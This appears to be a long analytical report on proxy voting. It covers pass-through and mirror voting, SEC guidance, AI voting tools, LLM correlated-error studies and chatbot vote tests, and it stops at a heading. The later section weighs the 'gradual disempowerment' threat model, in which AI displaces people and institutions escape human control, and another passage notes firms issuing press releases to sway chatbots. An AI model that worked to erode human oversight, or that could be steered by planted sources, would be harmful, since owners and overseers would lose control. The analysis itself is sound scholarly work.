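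Far more investors say they want a voice. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, which Almazora also reports, 85 percent said managers should consider their preferences and 55 percent expressed strong interest in programs like this one. Some of the gap between interest and participation may come from people who have never heard of Investor Choice, and some from the effort involved. In 2025, clients who held their funds directly with Vanguard could choose a policy inside their accounts, and participation was about 9 percent of their eligible assets. Vanguard's totals imply about 1.5 percent for everyone else. Direct clients may care more about voting, but the difference fits Daly's remark that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default setting. He was talking about managers who use proxy advice as their default, in a speech reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's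 *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026).

Other fund companies have similar programs. Broadridge counted more than 900 funds that offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). It also counted just over 400,000 enrolled shareholders, fewer than Vanguard alone reports, so the two companies must be counting differently.

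### What investors picked

Vanguard (2026) published the choices of its participating investors in September. The table weights them by assets, since a larger holding carries more votes.

| Policy | How it votes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's board recommends | 24% | 38% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | By the rules of the fund's own trustees | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly bring in revenue | 23% | 22% |
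| Glass Lewis ESG | For more disclosure on environmental, social and governance risks | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror Voting | In proportion to other shareholders' votes | 0.5% | 1% |

Investors who make no choice stay on the fund's own policy, and investors holding 28 percent of participating assets chose that policy too. Therefore, only about 2.7 percent of eligible assets are voted under any other policy. So far, pass-through voting has hardly reduced Vanguard's influence over how its funds vote.

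The choices seem to reflect what people want, since they vary with age and fund in ways that random clicking wouldn't produce. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that 38.8 percent of participants under 30 chose the Glass Lewis ESG policy, compared with 16.2 percent of those aged 62 to 80. In a Vanguard fund that screens companies on ESG criteria, 78 percent chose it. Vanguard thinks the policy's overall share fell in 2026 mainly because the newly added funds have different shareholders.

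Weighting by assets also hides how many people hold each view. In 2025, among Vanguard's direct clients, participating investors with less than $100,000 chose the ESG policy for 40 percent of their assets, compared with 13 percent for those with more than $5 million. The 38 percent for the board-aligned policy in 2026 is a share of assets, so the share of people who chose it could be quite different.

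### One choice, thousands of votes

Choosing a policy is a real decision, but a very broad one. In 2025, participants' choices directed votes on nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 company meetings. An investor can switch policies at any time but can't override the policy on an individual vote. The choice also carries over when Vanguard adds more of the investor's funds to the program. An investor who picked a policy in 2023 and never thought about it again would therefore still count as a participant, and the policy would now apply to more votes.

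This is closer to choosing a new default than to judging each question. The same is true of the custom policies at Glass Lewis, although those clients could write a rule about how many boards a director may sit on. A Vanguard investor chooses from five ready-made policies, three of which somebody else interprets. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page warns that votes under those three may differ from what an investor expected. Vanguard publishes short explanations of how each policy applied to a few prominent votes, such as the one on Tesla's executive pay, so investors can check those votes.

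Whoever chooses which voting policies to offer also has some power. Vanguard added the Egan-Jones policy in 2025, and it drew 23 percent of participating assets in its first season. Newly added funds account for part of that, but the policy also drew 12 and 16 percent in two broad funds that had been in the program since 2023. Vanguard had presumably left some of those investors without a suitable option for two years. Adding the policy gave them more say, but Vanguard made that decision for them.

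In retirement plans, the saver may not even choose the voting policy. Employers and other plan sponsors can choose for everyone in a plan, and nearly 80 of them had done so by 2026, covering more than a million savers. If the nurse's hospital picks the Egan-Jones policy, the hospital is deciding for her instead of Vanguard, and she may not know that either of them had a choice.

The popularity of the board-aligned policy raises a different problem, because shareholders vote partly to oversee directors, and this policy lets the directors decide how to cast the votes. When the board recommends its own re-election or defends the chief executive's pay, those votes can't act as a check on it, even though an investor may have good reasons to trust boards in general.

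Vanguard plans to extend voting choice to all its US equity index funds in 2027, which would raise eligible assets from $4 trillion to about $8 trillion, according to Segal. Investors have already picked policies for $120 billion in the funds due to join, or about 3 percent of the added assets. Based on that early figure, the expansion seems likely to add many participants without changing the participation rate much.

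### Agreeing not to vote

On December 2, 2026, the SEC (2026) said that managers and their clients may agree to less voting. A manager can not vote at all, always abstain, or use mirror voting, casting a fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. The agency also accepted pass-through voting, and a hybrid approach in which the manager votes only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule".

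The guidance changes less than that suggests. K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) points out that SEC staff had said in 2014 that managers and clients could agree on the scope of voting. In the new guidance, the commission itself endorses that view and focuses on "passive" strategies, which include index funds and many funds that pick shares by formula. The commission also asks managers to consider whether voting suits such clients at all.

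Atkins said the aim was to match voting with what clients want, not to increase or reduce the number of votes, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) describes the guidance as part of the Trump administration's campaign against environmental and social activism by investors. Both accounts could be true. There is also a decent economic argument for the change, since an index fund promises low fees and its manager earns almost nothing by voting well. But an index fund can't sell a badly run company that stays in the index, so voting is one of its few ways to influence that company.

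Owners could deliberately choose not to vote, but the beneficial owners may have no part in that decision. The SEC requires full disclosure and the client's informed consent for such an arrangement. A mutual fund manager's client is the fund itself, so the fund's board would normally give the consent. The fund might disclose the change in a document the nurse never opens, so she might not know that nobody votes her shares any more.

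Few investors have chosen not to vote when offered that option. Vanguard's "Not Voting" policy attracted 2 percent of participating assets in both 2023 and 2024. Mirror voting has been no more popular. Investors who pick a policy are probably keener on voting than those who don't, so these results don't show what the rest would choose.

### Mirroring is not neutral

Mirror voting looks modest, because the fund adds its weight to whatever other shareholders have decided. But it increases the power of everyone who still votes independently. Suppose index funds own 25 percent of a company and mirror the rest. The other shareholders, with 75 percent, now determine the whole result. If everyone votes, a founder with 10 percent of the shares commands 10 / 75, or 13.3 percent, of the effective vote. More generally, if mirroring funds hold a fraction *m* of the shares, a holder with fraction *w*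 commands

*w* / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 25 percent, a founder would need only a little over 37.5 percent of the shares to win every vote.

Low turnout increases the founder's share of the vote further. If shareholders outside the index funds vote only 60 of their 75 percent, including the founder's 10, the founder has 10 of 85 votes, or 11.8 percent, when the index funds vote independently. When the funds mirror the other votes, the founder's share rises to 10 of 60, or 16.7 percent.

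Different ways of stepping back can also produce different results. Suppose a company has 100 shares, index funds hold 25, and the other shareholders vote 42 to 33 in favor of a proposal. The table applies two Delaware rules. An ordinary proposal normally needs a majority of the shares present at the meeting, though companies can set another standard. A merger normally needs a majority of all shares.

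| What the index funds do | For | Against | Ordinary proposal | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against | 42 | 58 | Fails | Fails |
| Mirror the others | 56 | 44 | Passes | Passes |
| Abstain | 42 | 33 | Fails | Fails |
| Don't vote | 42 | 33 | Passes | Fails |

Abstaining defeats the ordinary proposal because the abstaining shares count as present, while leaving the ballot blank defeats only the merger. A manager who wants to stay out of the company's affairs still has to choose among these effects, probably before knowing what the votes will be about.

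Blank ballots, unlike abstentions, can also leave a meeting without a quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. According to Almazora, the SEC cited a working paper estimating that about 3 percent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part.

In practice, a fund has to copy other shareholders' votes before all of them are in. Vanguard uses the votes that beneficial owners have cast through Broadridge, generally as of the day before the meeting. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, holders of 60 might have voted 33 to 27 in favor by then. If the remaining 15 independent shares are then voted 4 for and 11 against, the independent shareholders oppose the proposal by 38 to 37. But the index funds have already split their 25 votes in proportion to the earlier count, 13.75 to 11.25, so the proposal passes by 50.75 to 49.25.

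The early count may also give automatic votes too much weight. Most Glass Lewis clients had the platform submit their ballots four days before the meeting, in time for the count. An analyst who waited for late news and voted on the final morning would miss the count. This hardly matters at Vanguard today, because about 1 percent of participating assets are on the policy, but it would matter if managers began mirroring with whole funds.

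### Who would be left to decide

Atkins complains that proxy advisors have outsized influence although they own no shares. That influence could grow if large index managers, which do their own research, stop deciding how to vote. If ISS's benchmark clients held 6 percent of a company and index funds with 25 percent voted in proportion to the other shareholders' votes, the benchmark clients would effectively control 8 percent of the vote.

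In the earlier example of 101 voters, the effect of mirroring depends on who does it. With 80 voters doing research and 21 copying an advisor, the majority was right 79 percent of the time. That falls to about 72 percent if 26 of the researchers mirror the other voters instead, and rises to about 96 percent if the 21 copiers mirror and all the researchers keep voting. The exact numbers rest on the same simple assumptions as before, but they suggest that mirroring would help most among managers who don't study their ballots. The SEC's focus on passive strategies also covers some managers who do study them.

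The hybrid approach looks better from this point of view. If special and activist-linked meetings are at most a tenth of the total, as at Glass Lewis, a manager with 3,000 meetings a year would have no more than about 300 to study, and could leave the routine ones alone. Its staff would have reason to look at a buyout like Dell's, because no automatic vote would go out in their place.

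## AI systems that prepare votes: JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and tests of language models

An asset manager that can't study 3,000 shareholder meetings a year can vote at fewer of them or find a cheaper way to study them. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm announced that it would replace proxy advisors' research on US companies with its own AI tool, Proxy IQ. Wells Fargo's wealth-management arm launched an in-house voting service three weeks later. Some press accounts describe a larger role for AI in these systems than the firms do.

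### What Proxy IQ does

In an internal memo quoted by The Daily Upside, JPMorgan described Proxy IQ as a tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data" from more than 3,000 annual meetings. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) says AI helps to assess company filings, collect data and summarize research. The firm says its stewardship team (31 members at the end of 2025) and its investment professionals work out the votes together under its own guidelines.

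According to Braswell and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal reported that Proxy IQ would also give portfolio managers recommendations. Rourke Reed writes in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers A Harbinger For The 2026 Proxy Season* that JPMorgan declined to comment on the report. Torrenzano (2026) claimed in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan had cut all ties with ISS and Glass Lewis and would "rely solely" on the platform.

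Whether Proxy IQ makes recommendations matters because a portfolio manager can simply accept a recommendation, but still has to form a view after reading a summary. Starting with the 2025 season, JPMorgan hid proxy advisors' recommendations from its staff to reduce what it calls the perception of undue influence. If the Journal's report is right, those staff again see a recommendation before they vote, now from JPMorgan's own software.

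In all of JPMorgan's examples from 2025, people made the decision. Its staff met with Tesla four times before voting for a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion to the chief executive. JPMorgan's portfolio managers disagreed about pay at Goldman Sachs, and the firm split its votes. But JPMorgan chose which votes to write about, and we can learn little from them about how it handles a vote on an unopposed director at a small company.

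JPMorgan's break with proxy advisors is also limited to US meetings, a narrower change than headlines suggested. Proxy IQ analyzes about 3,000 US meetings, under a third of the 10,182 meetings at which the firm voted in 2025. JPMorgan still uses an outside advisor when it has a conflict of interest or when regulations require it to delegate. In April 2026 it was still planning to add vote execution to its platform, so another firm was probably transmitting its voting instructions.

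### Wells Fargo's new rules and old supplier

Wells Fargo (2026) didn't mention AI when it announced its service. It said it would vote by its own custom policy and use Broadridge's technology for administration and vote processing. Broadridge added that its "custom policy engine" supplies data and research. This sounds much like what most of Glass Lewis's clients already bought, but from a different supplier. Broadridge may use AI somewhere in the process, but that isn't enough to support the claim in EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* that Wells Fargo has deployed AI to guide its votes.

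The service covers client accounts for which Wells Fargo both chooses the investments and has the right to vote the shares. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that it doesn't cover Wells Fargo's mutual funds, because another firm, Allspring, manages them and votes their shares. ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Launches In-House Voting System to Cut Reliance on Proxy Advisors* attributes the report that Wells Fargo has also dropped ISS to one unnamed source cited by the Wall Street Journal.

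Wells Fargo has gained control of its voting rules but now depends more on Broadridge, which already carried most ballots between companies and shareholders. If Broadridge's data are wrong, there may be no second supplier to notice the error. However, a single platform might have prevented T. Rowe Price's instruction on the Dell buyout from being lost between two firms' systems.

### Looking for an effect in the 2026 votes

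US funds had to report their votes for the year to June 2026 by the end of August, so the data to test Proxy IQ's effect should exist. But nobody seems to have published a compilation of those votes to compare with EIN Presswire's *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers*, which covers the previous year. The table shows how often JPMorgan and three larger managers voted "for" in that earlier year, excluding anti-ESG proposals.

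| Manager | Directors | Environmental proposals | Social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 97.6% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Vanguard | 96.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BlackRock | 94.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| State Street | 89.2% | 8.2% | 12.9% |

JPMorgan voted on 14,729 director elections and withheld support in only about 350. A program that voted for every director would have matched 97.6 percent of those votes. If Proxy IQ's votes resemble JPMorgan's earlier ones, that won't show that the software or the people using it evaluated individual directors closely.

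Shareholder proposals are a poor place to look for a change in JPMorgan's voting. EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) reports that the number of environmental and social proposals voted on fell 47 percent from 2025 to 2026. ISS's parent company counted a smaller drop. JPMorgan supported seven of 71 environmental proposals in 2025. If the number it voted on also fell 47 percent, it voted on about 38 in 2026, and each vote would change its support rate by 2.6 percentage points. Average support for shareholder proposals also rose to 27.9 percent, according to Randall, so JPMorgan might have supported more of them even without new software.

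Director elections are a better test, particularly if researchers compare the change in JPMorgan's votes with the change in other managers' votes at the same companies. The timing also helps a little, because JPMorgan's staff had already stopped seeing proxy advisors' recommendations in the 2025 season, so a change in 2026 would more likely come from the new research than from the loss of that advice.

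### Daly's case for AI agents

In his January 8, 2026 speech blaming the SEC for encouraging reliance on proxy advisors, Daly ended with what he called a plug for AI. He asked his audience to imagine an AI agent that would read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against the manager's values and produce recommendations "pretty much, for free", according to the text on CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps without instructions for each.

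Daly said managers would have to train the agents, review their output, and consider transparency, auditability and their fiduciary duties. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) stresses his view that AI shouldn't replace human judgment. He was speaking for himself, and these conditions are not SEC rules.

Daly didn't connect his remark about overriding defaults to AI, but it applies just as well to a ballot that an AI agent has filled in. An agent also reduces the work of producing recommendations but not the work of reviewing them. At 3,000 meetings with ten items each, spending two minutes per item takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Many managers could staff that, but in two minutes a reviewer can notice that a recommendation looks odd and can rarely check it against the filing.

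In the same speech, Daly asked why a manager votes at all if voting is so burdensome that it needs extensive outside help. He noted that SEC guidance from 2019 lets a manager and client agree that the manager will vote only in limited circumstances or not at all. Managers who can't review an AI agent's output therefore have an alternative to using the agent.

Glass Lewis' *AI and the Fiduciary Test* offers a more practical list of questions for managers buying such a tool: how the supplier governs its data, what standards the data meet, what the supplier's staff do, what the system is designed for, and who answers for exceptions. Glass Lewis sells human analysis and has an interest in making buyers wary of automation, but the questions are fair. It also concedes that automation can apply a policy more consistently than people do across thousands of ballots.

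### When different models make the same mistake

If every manager had its own AI, the AIs might at least make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this in large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

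On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

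Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the paper's regression implies that two unrelated models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions both got wrong. Buying the best model from a different supplier may therefore provide less independence than a manager expects.

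Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may choose those. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the correct answer and the study will count it as a shared error. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2024. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent legal benchmark, found more overlap. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

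Neither figure carries over directly to shareholder votes. Most ballot items offer only "for" and "against", so two models that are both wrong on such an item always agree, and whether they make mistakes on the same ballots is what matters.

The Colombian benchmark provides better evidence on that question because it also combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If each of the 15 models had been right 75 percent of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. As in the earlier example of 101 voters, errors don't cancel out when they fall on the same questions.

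Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to voting because each employer makes its own decision about the same people. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the applicants it rated in the top quarter, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably bad matches for the job, but a director whom several models misjudge could also lose the votes of many asset managers at once.

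In the simulation, employers hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random. Among the arrangements that used AI, results were worst when all employers shared a single model. Greater accuracy can therefore be worth some loss of independence, at least when the models are not identical.

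### How models vote on real proposals

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave a language model ISS's published guidelines and had it vote on shareholder proposals. They explain in ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* that the model received the sponsor's argument and management's reply for each proposal and had to answer "for" or "against". Its votes matched ISS's recommendations on 75 percent of proposals.

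That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often ISS voted each way in Lee and Souther's sample. By the Society for Corporate Governance's count, a program that always answered "against" would have matched ISS on 83 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2025, though Lee and Souther's sample is different. According to The Deal (2025), they also found that proposals the model backed got 2 to 6 percent more support than those it opposed, even after allowing for ISS's recommendation, a difference that a constant answer couldn't produce.

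On the other quarter of proposals, the model and ISS applied the same written rules and reached opposite answers. Lee and Souther suspect that companies influence ISS, because disagreements were more likely at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant. They may be right, but such companies may also face harder proposals, and a consultant may give ISS relevant facts that aren't in the two statements. Either way, an owner who adopts a written policy still leaves some votes to whoever interprets it or chooses the model that does.

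The test is also limited to shareholder proposals, an unusually convenient part of the ballot. Lee and Souther say in *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that they chose these proposals partly because the two statements contain the information that ISS's policies call for. A vote on a merger or a director requires other data, which a model could misread or fail to find.

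In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025, in which an activist investor nominated candidates against the company's. They don't report how many elections they tested. They work at Kekst CNC, a communications firm that has an interest in persuading companies that chatbots need managing.

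| Source of the recommendation | Share backing management |
|---|---|
| ISS | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| Four chatbots, average | 37% |
| Perplexity | 41% |
| Gemini | 23% |

Management won 59 percent of the actual contests, so the chatbots sided with activists much more often than shareholders did. This is odd because the contests were over, and the chatbots could search the web for the results. Estin and colleagues conclude that companies should treat each chatbot as a separate advisor, but only Gemini differed much from the others. Perplexity sided with management most often, at about 41 percent, so ChatGPT and Claude must have been at about 41 percent too for the average of the four to reach 37 percent.

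The chatbots were less consistent from one day to the next. When asked the same question at different times and places, an individual chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38 percent of contests. Daly's condition of auditability is therefore hard to meet with an ordinary chatbot, because asking again may not reproduce the vote. A manager would have to save the answer and its sources when the chatbot gives it.

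Replacing proxy advisors with a chatbot doesn't remove the advisors' influence. In tests, chatbots cited ISS's and Glass Lewis's recommendations more often than any other reason, in well over half of their responses. They weren't simply copying the recommendations, because they would then have backed management more often. But an asset manager could believe it had stopped using ISS while its chatbot was finding ISS's advice in the news and passing it on.

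A different kind of AI does better on the narrower goal of raising returns. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) used statistical prediction models rather than a chatbot. They started from regression discontinuity, which compares proposals that barely passed with those that barely failed. Whether a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9 percent is close to chance, so a later difference in share prices is probably due to whether the proposal passed. They then trained the models to predict which kinds of proposal help which kinds of company.

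Votes that agreed with these models were associated with higher stock returns and better long-term performance, while proxy advisors' recommendations added nothing. Shareholders also supported management's proposals too often. If the finding holds up, it is a serious argument for AI advice, because a sufficiently accurate recommendation can beat independent judgment even when many investors follow it. But evidence from close votes may not apply to lopsided ones, and an investor who cares about more than returns would want different advice.

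### An AI representative for each investor

Language models could also vote directly on behalf of fund investors. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor a model that learns their views from a questionnaire or an interview and predicts how they would vote. This would address low participation in pass-through voting and its reliance on ready-made policies. A nurse, for example, could have her model support climate proposals in general but make an exception for her hospital's suppliers.

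This is a research plan, and the authors haven't yet tested it on shareholders. They propose to compare the predictions with investors' real answers. They also warn that models may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that investors who delegate everything may lose interest in voting and eventually the ability to judge the issues.

The fund company also has some power because it chooses how to add up the predictions. Suppose three investors own 55, 25 and 20 percent of a fund, and their models predict a 40, 90 and 90 percent chance, respectively, that they would support a proposal. If the fund weights these chances by ownership, support is 62.5 percent. If it first turns each prediction into a yes or a no, support is 45 percent. Fulay and colleagues allow for either method, and for a fund to cast all its votes with the majority. Such a fund would vote for the proposal under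 the first method and against it under the second, and few investors would ever hear about the choice of method.

Their longer-term idea is for the model to predict how an investor would vote with more time and knowledge. That might produce better votes, but it also makes the representative harder to correct. If the nurse objects to a vote, the fund can answer that she would have agreed if she had studied the question.

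### Would anyone catch a wrong recommendation?

The tests above measured models on their own, so they don't show how often a person would overrule bad advice. Daly's case depends on that number, and a simple calculation shows why counting overrides isn't enough. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they mistakenly overrule. With only "for" and "against" to choose from, the share of correct votes after review is

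*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and reviewers correct 40 percent of its errors but also overrule 3 percent of its good recommendations. The final votes are then right 94.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than without review. Reviewers improve the votes only if they overrule fewer than about 2.1 percent of the good recommendations. As AI advice gets more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, and careless review becomes more likely to do harm.

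A manager could measure both rates by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, then correcting those votes before submitting them. It could also ask staff how they would vote on a sample of ballots before showing them the AI's recommendations. Neither would take much time if the sample were small.

Researchers might also use JPMorgan's voting records to estimate how much seeing a recommendation affects professional investors. JPMorgan's staff could see proxy advisors' recommendations in 2024 but not in 2025. If their agreement with ISS fell by more than it did at similar managers, the recommendations had probably been influencing their votes. Researchers would need to focus on topics where ISS's policies stayed the same, because ISS changed some of them in 2025. The study would measure the effect of advice from people, but the result seems a reasonable guide to the effect of AI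 advice shown on the same screen.

### Writing for machine readers

Lawyers writing on Mondaq already advise boards on how to write for AI, recommending consistent terms, clear cross-references and plain explanations of anything unusual. This would also help human readers, and a company does nothing wrong by explaining why its pay plan is unusual.

Estin and colleagues recommend something closer to marketing, and suggest testing whether issuing more press releases would "flood the zone". Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, and major business publications 6 percent. The chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that each side prepares for ISS and Glass Lewis. They often cited automated websites that reprint or condense company announcements, which can make one press release look like several independent sources.

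Their evidence shows what chatbots cite, but not that more releases would change a vote, and both sides in a contest can issue them. There is still an incentive to issue more, similar to the one companies already have to fit their pay plans to proxy advisors' rules. A chatbot that searches the open web is probably easier to influence this way than a tool like Proxy IQ, which works largely from company filings, although the company being judged writes most of that material too.

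### The forecast of more varied votes

Many lawyers expect AI to make shareholders' votes less alike. *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) forecasts that more managers will bring voting in-house, which would make outcomes harder to predict. *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that even funds run by the same manager will vote differently, because AI makes it cheaper to write detailed rules for each fund.

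Glass Lewis's records give this view some support, since clients with their own rules did depart from the benchmark. But JPMorgan already had its own guidelines before Proxy IQ, so its switch adds little variety. Most of the new variety would have to come from smaller managers that now use a proxy advisor's benchmark policy, and they are the least likely to build their own systems. Estin and colleagues expect most small and midsize institutions to use widely available chatbots, which would in effect become a new shared advisor. They think even large managers' own systems will probably run on one of the major language models.

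New suppliers could give managers more choice. The head of an investor group told The Daily Upside that AI could make it easier to enter the proxy advice business, and the lawyers on Mondaq report that some small entrants are already "completely AI-driven". Glass Lewis calls these rivals unproven. A manager might then have ten suppliers instead of two, but the ten would not be very independent if they all used the same two or three models. An update to one of those models could change many managers' votes in the same week, without the public notice that ISS gave when it dropped its diversity rule.

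The forecast seems most likely to be right about questions of values, such as lobbying disclosure, if managers write policies that reflect differences among their clients. It is less convincing on questions of fact, such as whether a pay target is demanding, because models reading the same filing may make the same mistake. Chatbots' inconsistency would also add some variety, but that variety would not reflect owners' preferences.

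In 2025 JPMorgan's funds split their votes on 2,198 of 100,672 proposals, most of them in the Americas. That share should grow if AI leads to more tailored policies and shrink if portfolio managers read the same AI summary and stop disagreeing, so JPMorgan's figures will provide an early test of AI's effect on its voting.

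## The gradual disempowerment argument tested against the voting cases

Proxy advisors, voting software and now AI tools have taken over much of the work of deciding how to vote shares, while people still do nearly everything else in the economy. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns what happens when AI takes over most of the other tasks too. The voting cases can therefore test some steps of the argument but provide little evidence about others.

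### The argument, step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) bases its hypothesis on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and paying customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can withhold their labour and money, which gives them bargaining power even where they have no formal right to decide.

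AI offers a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making. A company may switch only to keep up with its rivals, so the change can happen without a plot or an AI that wants power. Once an institution no longer needs people, they have to rely on formal controls such as votes, property and law to influence it. Those controls weaken too, because the people who hold them understand less of what they formally control and the institution loses less by ignoring them.

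The losses then spread. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-made media could persuade people that the handover is a good idea. The authors call the possible end point "global and permanent", a phrase quoted by one of their critics, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

The argument about companies concerns work and decisions much more than share ownership. In Jedlička's summary, AI replaces human labor, people lose their roles in economic decisions, and they become irrelevant as a result. They could keep legal title to their capital throughout.

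In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argued that owners would stay aware of what their AIs were doing and could change them. A co-author drew a comparison with absentee ownership and doubted that this was true even now: "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". The critic answered that companies mostly serve their shareholders' interests anyway, and that AI-run companies would probably also return most of their surplus to human owners.

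The Dell case suggests that both could be right. T. Rowe did not cast the vote its managers had chosen for its clients, but it compensated those clients, probably in part because it needed their business. Firms depend on clients in this way because people own savings, so the dependence could continue for some time after those people lose their jobs.

### Which steps the voting cases can test

The voting cases provide almost no evidence about the central step of the gradual disempowerment argument, the loss of dependence on people, because every company involved still needed them. Throughout the period, ISS employed analysts, and the companies whose shareholders were voting had human workers and customers.

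The closest parallel is the quorum, which makes a company depend on its shareholders for turnout. *Mirror Voting* (2026) estimates that one in ten meetings would have fallen short of a quorum if index funds had not voted. This estimate is uncertain, since the working paper the SEC cited gave a figure of 3 percent. Automatic ballots meet the quorum requirement, so the company still needs the shares but no longer needs the shareholders to show up or think about the question.

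Shareholder voting also hints at how much influence a formal right gives by itself. An established company that funds its investments from profits seldom needs new money from shareholders, so its board listens to them largely because the law gives them votes. *Fragmentation of shareholder power*, a summary of research on fund voting, cites the researchers Fisch and Schwartz, who say that managers had little regard for shareholders' views when millions of individuals held the votes, but that corporate leaders are now extraordinarily responsive to large institutions. The right to vote gave scattered owners little influence, which supports the claim that unused control weakens, but control recovered once somebody had enough shares and staff to use it.

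The gradual disempowerment argument's account of why people delegate only partly fits the voting cases. Managers did hand over their votes because studying them cost more than it earned, but regulators had also led them to think they must vote on everything. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) stresses how much the law shaped the outcome. The law compels some intermediaries to vote and bans others from voting, and mutual funds built up voting teams over two decades because policymakers gave them reasons to. A government that still wanted human oversight of AI-run capital could similarly require it, even where it was unprofitable.

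The voting cases provide the most direct evidence on the weakening of formal control, and that evidence is mixed. Glass Lewis's larger clients mostly chose their own rules, while many smaller ones let the benchmark decide every vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to AI is disempowering only when it distorts people's picture of reality, their value judgments or their actions.

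By this test, a manager who writes a detailed policy and lets software apply it keeps control. T. Rowe lost control of the Dell ballot because the vote it cast contradicted its decision. A small manager who has never checked what is in the benchmark is harder to classify, since it may have no false beliefs and no view that the software's votes could contradict. Many of the owners in the voting record are probably like this.

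*Who's in Charge?* also describes how individual cases could add up to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their results depart from human values. Proxy advice is a modest example, since ISS's clients kept paying for advice that, on several topics, moved their votes away from those of informed funds.

The cases offer hardly any evidence that losses of human influence spread from one part of society to another. Default voting may have made executive pay more uniform, but nobody has shown that it weakened democracy or changed the culture. In 2025, politicians seem to have influenced proxy advisors more than the reverse. This connects two systems, but people in government gained influence over voting, whereas the hypothesis requires human losses in one system to cause losses in the next.

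### A written policy and a trained model

Anyone can read ISS's benchmark policy, and a client can often see which rule led ISS to recommend a vote against a director. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that, compared with proxy advisors, AI moves judgment into the design of the model, the training data, the weight given to each variable and the procedure for overriding the result. Those choices matter as much as a voting policy but are less visible.

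However, written policies did not settle every vote. ISS's analysts and Lee and Souther's language model sometimes applied the same guidelines differently. Custom policies are also usually confidential.

A model may be easier to test than a team of analysts. Before the season, a manager could run it on thousands of invented ballots, changing one fact at a time. If a director's attendance falls from 76 to 74 percent and the vote doesn't change, the model isn't applying a 75 percent rule. No client could test ISS's analysts this way. But the test is only useful if the supplier doesn't change the model and the model gives consistent answers, and the chatbots in Estin and colleagues' study often changed their answers. Losing a readable policy therefore matters most for managers who don't test the model, and they are also the least likely to read a policy now.

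### Responsibility under the law

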